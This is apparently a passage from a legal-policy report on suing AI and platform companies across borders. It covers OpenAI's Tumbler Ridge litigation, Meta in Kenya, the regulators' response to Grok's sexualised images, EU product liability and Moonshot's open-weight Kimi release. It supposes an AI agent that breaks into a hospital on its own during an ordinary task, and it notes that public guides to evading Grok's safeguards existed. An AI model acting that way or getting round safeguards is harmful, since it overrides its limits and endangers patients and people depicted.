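OpenAI has taken the opposite position in Ontario, where Canadian news publishers are suing it over copyright. It wanted an American court to hear the case but lost its appeal in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). In both cases OpenAI argued against the court its opponents had chosen, though its positions are not strictly inconsistent, since the facts of each case are in different places.

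In the hospital case, an American developer would make the same motion, and under *Piper* the court would give the family's choice of court less weight because they are foreign. In version one, the family could answer as the Tumbler Ridge families have, and it would help if B's government joined them.

### Duty, cause and time

On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suits on other grounds. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, argued that ChatGPT had acted much like a psychotherapist for the shooter, and relied on the California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Press reports up to 5 December mention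 no decision on this motion or the one about Canada.

Even if there is a duty, the plaintiffs must prove proximate cause, a link between the carelessness and the injury that is close enough to justify liability. As in English law, someone else's deliberate crime can break that link, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. The families would have to show that the police, if warned in mid-2025, would probably have prevented the shooting eight months later. That depends largely on what Canadian officials knew and could have done, so OpenAI stresses where the witnesses are.

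Part of the plaintiffs' case may be easier to prove because it concerns what the chatbot wrote. On 3 December Judge Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge withheld passages involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The hospital family would need the same kind of evidence, because a log of the model helping the criminal enter the hospital's network would connect the company to the death far more directly than a failure to call the police. The First Amendment defence would also be harder to apply to working attack code, and harder still to an agent that broke in by itself.

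The family's claim could be dismissed as too late before a court considers any of these questions. California gives victims two years to sue, but that period can start later if they could not reasonably have known the cause of their injury. A family who learned only from a late police report that the criminal had used an AI model could therefore still be in time. The Rohingya refugees could not persuade the trial judge that they had sued in time, even though they had fled their country.

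### Whether closing the courts could be a breach

Barrett suggested that the political branches or "other international actors" might give victims redress. If the United States owed foreign victims a remedy under international law, any branch could provide it, and the United States could not excuse a failure to do so by saying that the Supreme Court had left the matter to Congress. It is harder to determine whether the United States owes them a remedy.

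Older international law was fairly open to holding states responsible for harms their subjects did to foreigners. Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whom the American founders read, held that a ruler who refused to make a subject repair an injury to foreigners became in some measure an accomplice in it. This helps explain why the founders wanted federal courts to hear such claims. Under modern law, a state's responsibility depends on whether it broke a duty of its own. Human rights texts recommend that home states provide remedies, but claimants who seek them face the limits on jurisdiction that defeated the villagers of Bil'in.

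The UN Convention against Torture seems to be the best source of a duty in the *Cisco* case, because it requires each member state to ensure that torture victims in its legal system can get compensation. But the United States joined in 1994 on the stated understanding that it had to allow private suits only for torture in territory under its jurisdiction. The committee that monitors the treaty reads the duty more broadly, though its reading does not bind the US government. A right to a fair hearing would not create the duty either. When relatives of people killed in the NATO bombing sued in Italy, the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of that right, because Italian law gave them no claim for a court to hear.

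The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders include a more modest rule, that a state must not discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury when it gives people at risk access to its courts. B could argue that *Piper* breaks this rule by giving less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court. The United States would answer that *Piper* is about convenience, and that the articles cover only harm caused through physical consequences, which excludes AI anyway.

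*Cisco* alone is therefore probably not a breach, since it removed one kind of claim and left tort law in place. B would have a stronger complaint if A's judges also dismissed the family's tort claim, and B's courts had no power over the company or could not enforce a judgment against it. The Falun Gong plaintiffs are worse off than the family, even if the United States did breach a duty to them, because governments normally bring such complaints for their own nationals, and China will not bring one for people it is accused of torturing.

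Congress could reverse the ruling by creating a new right to sue, but the statute would have to cover injuries abroad explicitly, because courts presume that American statutes apply only within the United States. The same presumption would affect the SAFE AI Act's proposed liability for harm that AI models do to third parties. If Congress passed the draft without mentioning foreign victims, the hospital family would have to argue that the relevant conduct was the developer's and took place in the United States.

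## Meta in Kenya: suing a foreign technology company over deaths in Ethiopia

The Rohingya refugees sued Meta in its home courts and lost. Two Ethiopians have instead sued the company in Kenya, over Facebook posts from the 2020 to 2022 war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia. The killing at the centre of the case happened in Ethiopia, but a contractor's staff in Nairobi reviewed Facebook posts from much of Africa. Kenyan judges have so far let the claim go ahead. The case is relevant to whether the hospital patient's family could sue outside the developer's home state, and to how useful a judgment there would be.

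### The posts and the petition

In October 2021, Facebook users accused Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia, of supporting Tigrayan rebels. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* that the posts gave his home address and that one urged readers to "drink his blood". His son, Abrham Meareg, reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November, men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Abrham says that Facebook replied eight days after the killing and agreed that the posts had broken its rules.

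Fisseha Tekle, who works for Amnesty International and lives in Kenya, joined the case because posts had falsely called him an agent of the Tigrayan party. He says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The third petitioner is the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group. The three filed the petition on 14 December 2022.

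The petitioners want Meta to pay 250 billion Kenyan shillings into a fund for victims of ordinary posts and 50 billion for victims of sponsored posts, a total of about $2.4 billion when they filed. According to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*, they also want Meta to change Facebook's algorithm so that it stops promoting viral hate and demotes death threats, and to hire enough moderators for the region.

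These demands mostly concern how Meta built and staffed Facebook. The petitioners say Facebook's recommendation system spread incitement, and that Meta protected African users less well than others. Foxglove, a British non-profit supporting the case, told Goldberg that Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, who together spoke three of the country's 86 languages. Meta has said it employs staff with local expertise and treats Ethiopia as a high priority, although less than a tenth of the population uses Facebook.

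AI developers have reason to watch claims about design, because these don't depend on who wrote the harmful words. In version three of the hospital case, the family would make this kind of claim, about how the company built and supervised its agent. The complaint that Meta ignored reports is closer to version one.

Causation is still untested. Meareg told Goldberg that the killers quoted Facebook posts to defend what they had done. If he can prove that, the link between the posts and the death would be much firmer than in most cases about online incitement.

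### What the High Court decided

Meta asked the court to strike out the petition, and the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) records its arguments. Meta said that it was a Delaware company with no employees or equipment in Kenya, and that its contractor there had stopped moderating in March 2023. It argued that the events had happened in Ethiopia, where the Kenyan constitution does not apply, and that Facebook's terms of service sent disputes to courts in California. It also argued that an order to change the algorithm could not be carried out in Kenya.

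Justice Mugambi rejected the application on 3 April 2025. Kenyan courts strike out only hopeless claims, and the two sides disagreed about the facts on which Meta relied. The judge found that the moderators linked the case to Kenya, because their acts or omissions in Nairobi might have affected human rights in other countries. This brought the petition within Article 165(3)(b) of the constitution, which lets the High Court decide whether someone has violated or threatened a right in the Bill of Rights. He considered that the terms of service did not prevent the court from hearing the petition, because it raised serious constitutional questions.

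A claim like this is possible because Kenya's Bill of Rights, unlike a human rights treaty, binds companies as well as the state. In an earlier ruling on the moderators' own claims, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that the constitution did not apply to it as a foreigner. The reasoning about Nairobi partly resembles *Wieder*, in which the European Court of Human Rights protected people abroad because the interference with their messages took place in Britain.

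Reuters' *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reported that the ruling allows the company to be sued there, which is true only for now. Justice Mugambi also asked the Chief Justice to appoint at least three judges to hear the petition. He left them to decide, among other questions, whether the court has jurisdiction over digital decisions made in Kenya that affect rights in other countries, "and the vice-versa". The reverse case matters more for most countries, because decisions about an AI model are made elsewhere and the harm is suffered at home.

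Meta appealed, and in October 2026 Foxglove expected the Court of Appeal's decision "any day now". The High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November. It is not clear whether the Chief Justice has named the judges. The case has not reached trial almost four years after the petitioners filed it.

### The moderators' own claims

Kenyan courts had already accepted jurisdiction over Meta in two employment cases. Daniel Motaung, a South African, reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for Meta's contractor, Sama. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta over irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Meta said it was "not resident, domiciled, nor trading in Kenya", according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). In February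 2023 the judge held that it was too early to remove Meta from the case.

The next month 183 other moderators sued, alleging unfair dismissal and that Meta had told its new contractor not to hire them. A judge treated Meta as their "true employer", partly because they had worked with its software. The EastAfrican's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals over jurisdiction in both cases in September 2024. But The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that the court set aside orders about working conditions because the judge had in effect decided the issue before a trial.

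These claimants have also had to wait, because the labour court postponed rulings planned for 12 February 2026, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). The dispute was still in the news that November.

The moderators had an easier argument than Meareg, because they worked in Nairobi and say they suffered the harm there. Meareg has to persuade the judges that work done in Nairobi gives them jurisdiction over a case about a death in Ethiopia.

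### Jurisdiction without an office or a contractor

The moderators in Nairobi, or their supervisors, may have failed to remove the posts, but they did not design the recommendation system. The new judges could therefore hear Meareg's complaint about moderation and decline the one about the algorithm, which is the part of his case most like a claim against an AI developer.

A company can also end its link to a country. In April 2026, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported further job losses at the contractor. Leaving does not block a claim over earlier events, since Justice Mugambi accepted jurisdiction two years after the moderation had stopped. But a company's departure may make governments cautious. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side.

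Some AI developers have also used contractors in Kenya. Workers there who processed violent text for OpenAI could rely on the moderators' cases if they sued over their working conditions. But their work would hardly help a Kenyan hospital sue over a break-in, because labelling text did not cause the break-in.

If a company has no office or relevant contractor in the country, a court there would have to rely on the company's local users, the money it earns from them, or the damage done there. Courts disagree about whether users and money are enough. Motaung's lawyers argued that Meta offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue in Kenya, and Nothias thinks this helped to persuade the judge. In 2022 an Australian appeal court found an arguable case that Facebook carried on business in Australia by placing cookies on users' devices, despite having no office there. The Supreme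 Court of Canada was stricter in *Club Resorts v Van Breda* (2012), holding that a website people can reach, or advertising aimed at them, is not enough by itself to count as carrying on business in a province. Ontario's courts have nevertheless let the news publishers' copyright claim against OpenAI proceed.

Damage is the most widely accepted of these links. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch market gardener's complaint that a French mine had polluted the Rhine with salt. It held that the victim could sue either where the damage occurred or where the pollution began. That rule covers defendants based in the EU, but English courts can also hear claims against foreign companies over damage suffered in England. American courts require more than the injury. In *Ford v Montana* (2021), the US Supreme Court let people sue Ford where the accidents had happened because the company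 had extensively served the market there.

The hospital family would be in a better position than Meareg, since it would be suing in the country where the patient died. If the company sold its model to customers in B, courts in B could probably hear a claim in version one or three under almost any of these approaches. The company's terms of service should not matter, because the patient never accepted them. In version two, the damage would still have happened in B, but the company could argue that it had only published a file and had not directed anything at B.

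The family should still expect a long argument about jurisdiction. In Shipton's *Courts push back on Meta's legal strategy*, a lawyer at the campaign group Global Witness says the group searched three years of content moderation claims against Meta outside the United States and Ireland, and that Meta had challenged the local court's jurisdiction in every case it found. Global Witness is an interested party in the Kenyan case, but OpenAI has also challenged the local court's jurisdiction in Canada.

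### Taking the judgment to the company's assets

Suppose B's court orders the company to pay and the company refuses. The court may be able to seize any property the company has in B, or money that customers there owe it. A company that wants to keep selling in B also has a commercial reason to pay. Otherwise the family must ask a court in a country where the company has assets, most likely A, to recognise the judgment.

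A court asked to recognise a foreign judgment does not normally retry the case, but it does check, by its own standard, whether the foreign court had power over the defendant. The English standard can be strict. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a Texas judgment that people injured by asbestos there had won against an English mining group, because the group had neither been present in the United States nor submitted to the Texas court. English courts will therefore hear a claim because the damage happened in England, but will not enforce a foreign judgment that rests on the same ground. Canadian courts are more generous and ask whether the dispute had a real and substantial connection with the foreign court.

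In the United States, the rules on enforcing foreign judgments come mainly from state law. California's statute lists several links between a defendant and the foreign country that are enough for jurisdiction, including a local office whose business gave rise to the claim, and California judges may accept others. A defendant that goes to the foreign court only to contest its jurisdiction does not submit to it by doing so. Meta's argument that it has no presence in Kenya may therefore help it in Nairobi and, if it loses there, in California.

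The statute covers only judgments for money, so it would not help the petitioners enforce an order to change Facebook's algorithm. American judges are also wary of foreign orders about speech. In 2001 a federal judge in California held that the First Amendment barred enforcement of a French order about Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's auction site, although an appeals court later dismissed Yahoo's case on other grounds. Meta could argue that a Kenyan award over users' posts also conflicts with American policy on free speech. That argument would be much weaker against an award over a break-in at a hospital.

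### Chevron and Ecuador

The best-known failure to collect a foreign judgment began in 1993, when residents of the Ecuadorian Amazon sued Texaco in New York over oil pollution. Texaco argued that the case belonged in Ecuador, and the American courts agreed once it had promised to accept the Ecuadorian courts' jurisdiction. Chevron had taken over Texaco by the time the residents sued in Ecuador in 2003. An Ecuadorian court found Chevron liable in 2011, and the country's highest court later set the sum at about $9.5 billion, but Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador to seize.

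Chevron sued the residents' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, and others in New York before the residents had tried to enforce the judgment in the United States. In 2014 Judge Lewis Kaplan found that Donziger's team had written much of the judgment and promised the Ecuadorian judge $500,000. He barred the defendants from enforcing it in any American court, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2016. Donziger denies the bribery, and Chevron had paid its main witness, a former Ecuadorian judge who later admitted that parts of his account were untrue. But the finding about who wrote the judgment also rested on passages that matched the team's unpublished papers, and an international arbitration tribunal agreed in 2018 that the judgment was fraudulent.

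Fraud on that scale is unusual, so this case doesn't show that American courts ignore foreign judgments. The attempt to collect in Canada may be a better guide to what honest claimants could face. The residents tried to reach the assets of Chevron's Canadian subsidiary, but in 2018 Ontario's appeal court refused to allow it because the subsidiary was a separate company that did not owe the debt. The hospital family could have the same trouble if their judgment was against the parent but the developer's local company held the money, so they should sue both where they can.

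Texaco agreed to accept Ecuador's courts but kept the right to oppose enforcement of their judgments. Other foreigners could face the same problem if an American judge sends their case to their home courts. The Tumbler Ridge families, or the hospital family, would want to know exactly what a developer had promised before a judge relied on it.

A court can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment because of the law it rests on. In 2009 a federal judge in Florida refused to enforce a $97 million Nicaraguan award to banana workers who said a pesticide had made them sterile. The award rested on a special statute that, among other things, presumed that the pesticide had caused the injury and left the companies no real chance to prove otherwise. An appeals court agreed in 2011. If a statute in B makes AI developers strictly liable, courts in A should still enforce judgments under it as long as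 it treats local and foreign developers alike and lets them contest causation. If B wrote the statute so that foreign developers always lost, the family might win easily in B but collect nothing in A.

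## Grok's sexualised images: regulators and product liability in the affected state

Claimants who win in B's courts can collect only from assets the judgment can reach. When the developer runs the model on its own servers, B's regulators can act more directly by pressing the developer to change the service or by blocking it. The best evidence of how this works comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's American company xAI. At the end of 2025 people found that Grok would edit photographs to undress real people on request, and governments in several countries acted within days.

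### What Grok produced

Grok has its own website and app, but much of the trouble came from the version built into X, a social network in the same corporate group. Users could reply to someone's photo with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that users had Grok undress children and put them in sexualised positions.

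AI Forensics, a research non-profit, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those appeared to show women. Some of these pictures were probably lawful, since adults can ask for a swimsuit picture of themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle treats 23,000 as a minimum, but the figure is scaled up from a sample, and nobody has checked each image against the law.

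The company seems to have put little effort into preventing this. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

### Blocks and investigations

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X two notices and thought the company's replies relied too much on user reports of abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February but kept the option of blocking Grok again. Both governments ended the matter within about three weeks, without a court case or help from the United States, but neither won anything for the victims.

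Britain and the EU opened formal investigations, which are slower. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began its case on 12 January against the Irish company that provides X. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists Ofcom's questions, including whether the company properly assessed the risk of illegal content and took proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

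Ofcom also planned to use its own accounts to test X and Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified users see pornography. Almost eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom had not announced even a provisional finding.

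The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reported on Grok's risks before building it into the service. Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in any of X's three annual risk reports. X might argue that Grok is a different company's service, but Vergnolle concludes that it is either part of X or closely enough related to belong in the reports. The case was still open in early December.

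### What the company changed

X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, which did not satisfy the regulators. In mid-January it announced technical measures to prevent users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X also promised that Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal. Ofcom (2026) called the measures a welcome development but kept its case open.

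With that last promise, the company was using each country's rules to decide what its model would do there, so people in a state that had banned such images could expect more protection. But a restriction of this kind normally depends on where the user is, so it doesn't protect a woman in Malaysia if the man editing her photo lives in a country with no such ban.

The changes only partly worked. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. Reuters may have run its tests before some of the fixes. In June, however, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides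 to evading the restrictions were also public. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, is more positive. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he gave X as an example of a company that "has changed". He may not have been thinking mainly of Grok, because X had also promised Ofcom in May to deal faster with terrorist and hate content.

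### The American response

No government appears to have accused the United States of breaking international law over the images. The regulators' statements concern X and xAI's duties under local law. The affected states dealt with the companies, as Australia did with OpenAI.

The US government objected to what foreign regulators might do. In January 2026 a senior State Department official, Sarah Rogers, said that nothing was off the table if Britain banned X. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports Musk's claim that Britain wanted to suppress free speech. In December 2025 the State Department had announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and the head of the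 Center for Countering Digital Hate.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in an EU court, where the company is challenging a €120 million fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports the Commission's answer that making laws to protect its citizens is the EU's "sovereign right". The Commission imposed that fine for other matters, including misleading verification badges, but any fine over Grok would come under the same Act, so it can expect similar opposition.

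The Justice Department's support for X in court does not make X's conduct attributable to the United States. Under Article 11, a state must adopt the conduct as its own, and the department was only opposing a fine. Trade pressure would also be hard to challenge. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that an American embargo and cuts in aid did not breach the customary rule against intervening in other states' affairs. A particular tariff could still break a trade treaty.

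Other American authorities viewed the images much as the foreign regulators did. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and demanded two days later that it stop. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The Act has also required platforms since May 2026 to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. If a state accused the United States of lacking due diligence, this record would help the American defence, although the 48-hour rule applies only after an image has been published.

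### How far an affected state's power reaches

Indonesia could block Grok, whereas the United States could not stop fumes from Canada's Trail smelter at the border. The developer of a hosted model can also change the service to comply with another state's rules without its home state's permission.

A developer complies to keep its access to the market. X faced demands from Indonesia, Malaysia, Britain, the EU and California in the same few weeks, so it is impossible to know which one led it to act. A small country acting alone would have much less influence. The developer might accept being blocked there, and the country would then lose the model's lawful uses while anyone with a virtual private network could still reach it. A small country also has more to fear from American tariffs than the EU does.

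Regulators also need a statute that covers the service. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not cover chatbots that do not let users share content with one another, do not search several websites and cannot make pornography. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok. It considered a case about age checks instead, while Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI. Blocking a site was legally possible, but Ofcom stressed that the law sets a high bar because of the effect on free expression.

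The EU's AI Act now has a rule for this case. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems that make child abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban covers general chatbots as well as dedicated "nudifier" apps, unless they have adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

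National authorities have to enforce the ban, and not all of them are ready. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports a complaint by 81 members of the European Parliament that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper framework for it. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge a law, but this fits the findings of *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), which searched 200 websites and linked about one in six women in the European Parliament to deepfake pornography. It found that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites. Regulators have most power over companies that want to stay in their market, and the operators of these sites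 hardly care about that.

Shultz and colleagues also criticise EU rules for acting after the harm is done and relying on victims to find the pictures. A fine would not compensate the people whose pictures Grok sexualised, because the money goes to public funds.

In version one of the hospital case, B could require the AI company to watch for hacking as a condition of selling in B. But unlike Indonesia, B would gain little by blocking the model, because the criminal could be anywhere. B would need the company to supervise its customers in every country, so A could more fairly object that B was regulating the whole world. The same is true of the agent in version three. In version two, there is no service for B to change or block.

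### A new claim for victims in the EU

Victims who want compensation need their own legal claim, and EU countries will soon give them a new one. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law, and national parliaments have until 9 December 2026 to adopt its rules. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it will apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so the people Grok undressed in images in January cannot use it.

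Liability under the directive is strict, so a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Suppose that in March 2027 a stranger uses a new version of Grok on X to edit a photo of a teacher in Lyon so that she appears undressed. Her pupils see the picture. She develops depression, needs therapy and cannot work for four months.

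xAI might first say that Grok was on the market before the cut-off date. The teacher would answer that a substantially modified product counts as a new one from the time of the change, even if the change came through a software update. That should work for a new model, but not for a minor patch.

She must then show that the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The court considers how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. After January 2026, xAI can hardly argue that it did not expect people to use Grok to make sexualised images.

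The new ban gives the teacher another argument, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. xAI could object that the ban protects dignity and privacy rather than health, and no court has ruled on that. It could also say that its safeguards were adequate and the stranger used one of the published tricks to evade them. That would be a good defence if the evasion took skill, but not if a plain request was enough.

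xAI would hold much of the evidence. Once the teacher has made her claim plausible, perhaps with a screenshot and a medical certificate, the court can order the company to disclose what it has, such as a log of the request, its tests of the filter and earlier complaints. If xAI fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the teacher has shown that it is likely. xAI can rebut any of these presumptions.

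The stranger's part in the harm matters much less under the directive than in negligence. In *Smith v Littlewoods* the vandals' crime helped the cinema's owners escape liability, but under the directive a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect that also caused the damage. The teacher would still have to connect her illness to this picture. If the stranger had also posted fakes made with other tools, the company would dispute how much of her illness Grok's picture had caused.

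### Illness, not humiliation

The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. Diagnosed depression should qualify. The teacher could then recover her lost earnings, the cost of therapy and, as far as French law allows, compensation for her suffering.

Suppose the stranger did the same to her colleague, who was furious and ashamed but did not fall ill. The colleague would get nothing under the directive, because an invasion of privacy or a damaged reputation is not enough by itself. She would have to turn to national privacy law or the EU's data protection regulation, which allows compensation for non-material harm. Most people whom Grok's images showed undressed were probably in the colleague's position.

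### Who answers for a foreign maker

The teacher can sue xAI as the manufacturer, but she may not have to pursue it in the United States. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes the importer liable, as well as any EU representative the manufacturer has authorised in writing. X's Irish company is the obvious candidate for importer if it places Grok on the EU market. Vergnolle's conclusion that Grok is part of X or a related system was about platform law, but it would support treating the Irish company as the importer. A French judgment against an Irish company would be enforceable in Ireland with few formalities, so the teacher would avoid the problems that defeated the Ecuadorian claimants.

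The teacher's claim may be harder if the stranger used Grok's own website, since an American company that serves European users directly may have no importer. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative's mandate covers duties under that Act. A court would have to decide whether the representative is also liable for a defective product. If not, the teacher would be left with a judgment against xAI that is difficult to collect in the United States.

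If B were an EU country and the attack involved a product that the directive covers, the hospital patient's family could claim for the death. The hospital could not claim for its computers, because only individuals can claim under the directive. The family's case would be strongest in version three, since people do not expect an agent doing an ordinary task to break into a hospital. The company might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Most EU countries allow this defence, but it would be unconvincing after July 2026. In version one, the family would have to persuade the court that a model is defective if a criminal can get hacking help from it, even though security testers need much of the same help.

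The directive gives no claim against A, and it provides compensation rather than an order to change the model. British victims cannot use it. Their equivalent is a 1987 statute based on the old directive, and lawyers still disagree about whether it treats standalone software as a product.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include kinds of harm that product liability leaves out. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output.

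In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the revised product rules made a second law unnecessary. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, objected that victims would face differing national laws.

The proposal's withdrawal probably made little difference to the teacher's colleague. She needs a law that compensates humiliation, which the proposal left to each country. She would also have little trouble proving where the picture came from, since Grok posted it in public. The proposal might have helped the hospital family more, because its presumption could have connected the company's poor monitoring to the help its model gave the criminal. The family would still have had to prove that this help led to the patient's death.

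## Kimi K3.1 Pro: responsibility after a model's weights are public

Regulators could press X to change Grok because the company runs Grok on its own servers. They cannot control an open-weight model this way once people have downloaded its trained parameters, or weights. Version two of the hospital case involves such a model and has been the hardest for the patient's family at almost every step. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a very capable model after deliberately weakening its hacking skills. The release helps show how much responsibility remains once other people have copies.

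### What Moonshot did

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Between those dates, people could use it only through Moonshot's own services. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which the company released in July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page.

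According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot disclosed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later training. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

The company then measured the effect of the cuts by giving the model three attempts to turn each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, into a working attack. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

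Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is too generous, because the developers of closed models can watch for hackers and close their accounts. A fairer one is with models that people can already download. By Moonshot's count, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro was not the most dangerous open model either.

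### What the developer loses

Once the weights are public, Moonshot cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or correct mistakes in them. Other people can remove a model's safeguards, and Forkast points out that copies can run offline. Leaving hacking material out of the training is probably harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because someone would have to teach the model the skill, though further training could restore some of it.

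This limits what B can ask of A. A state must end a continuing breach, but A could only order Moonshot to stop distributing the files, and the criminal would keep their copy.

Publishing a model's weights does not always end all control over it, though. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run, and K3.1 Pro has as many parameters. A criminal would probably have to rent powerful servers or use a company that hosts the model. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that Moonshot was discussing such hosting with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in return for a share of the revenue. A hosting company can see requests and close accounts, so the case would again resemble version one, with the host in the developer's place and perhaps in a third state. But smaller open models do run on private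 machines, and a well-funded group could run a large one itself.

### State money and state control

The person who attacked the hospital had no ties to State A or the developer, so the attack is not A's act, however close A is to the developer. But if A and the developer are closely enough connected, the release of the model's weights could be A's act. Governments often suspect such a connection between the Chinese state and Chinese developers, so Moonshot, which develops Kimi, is a useful test case.

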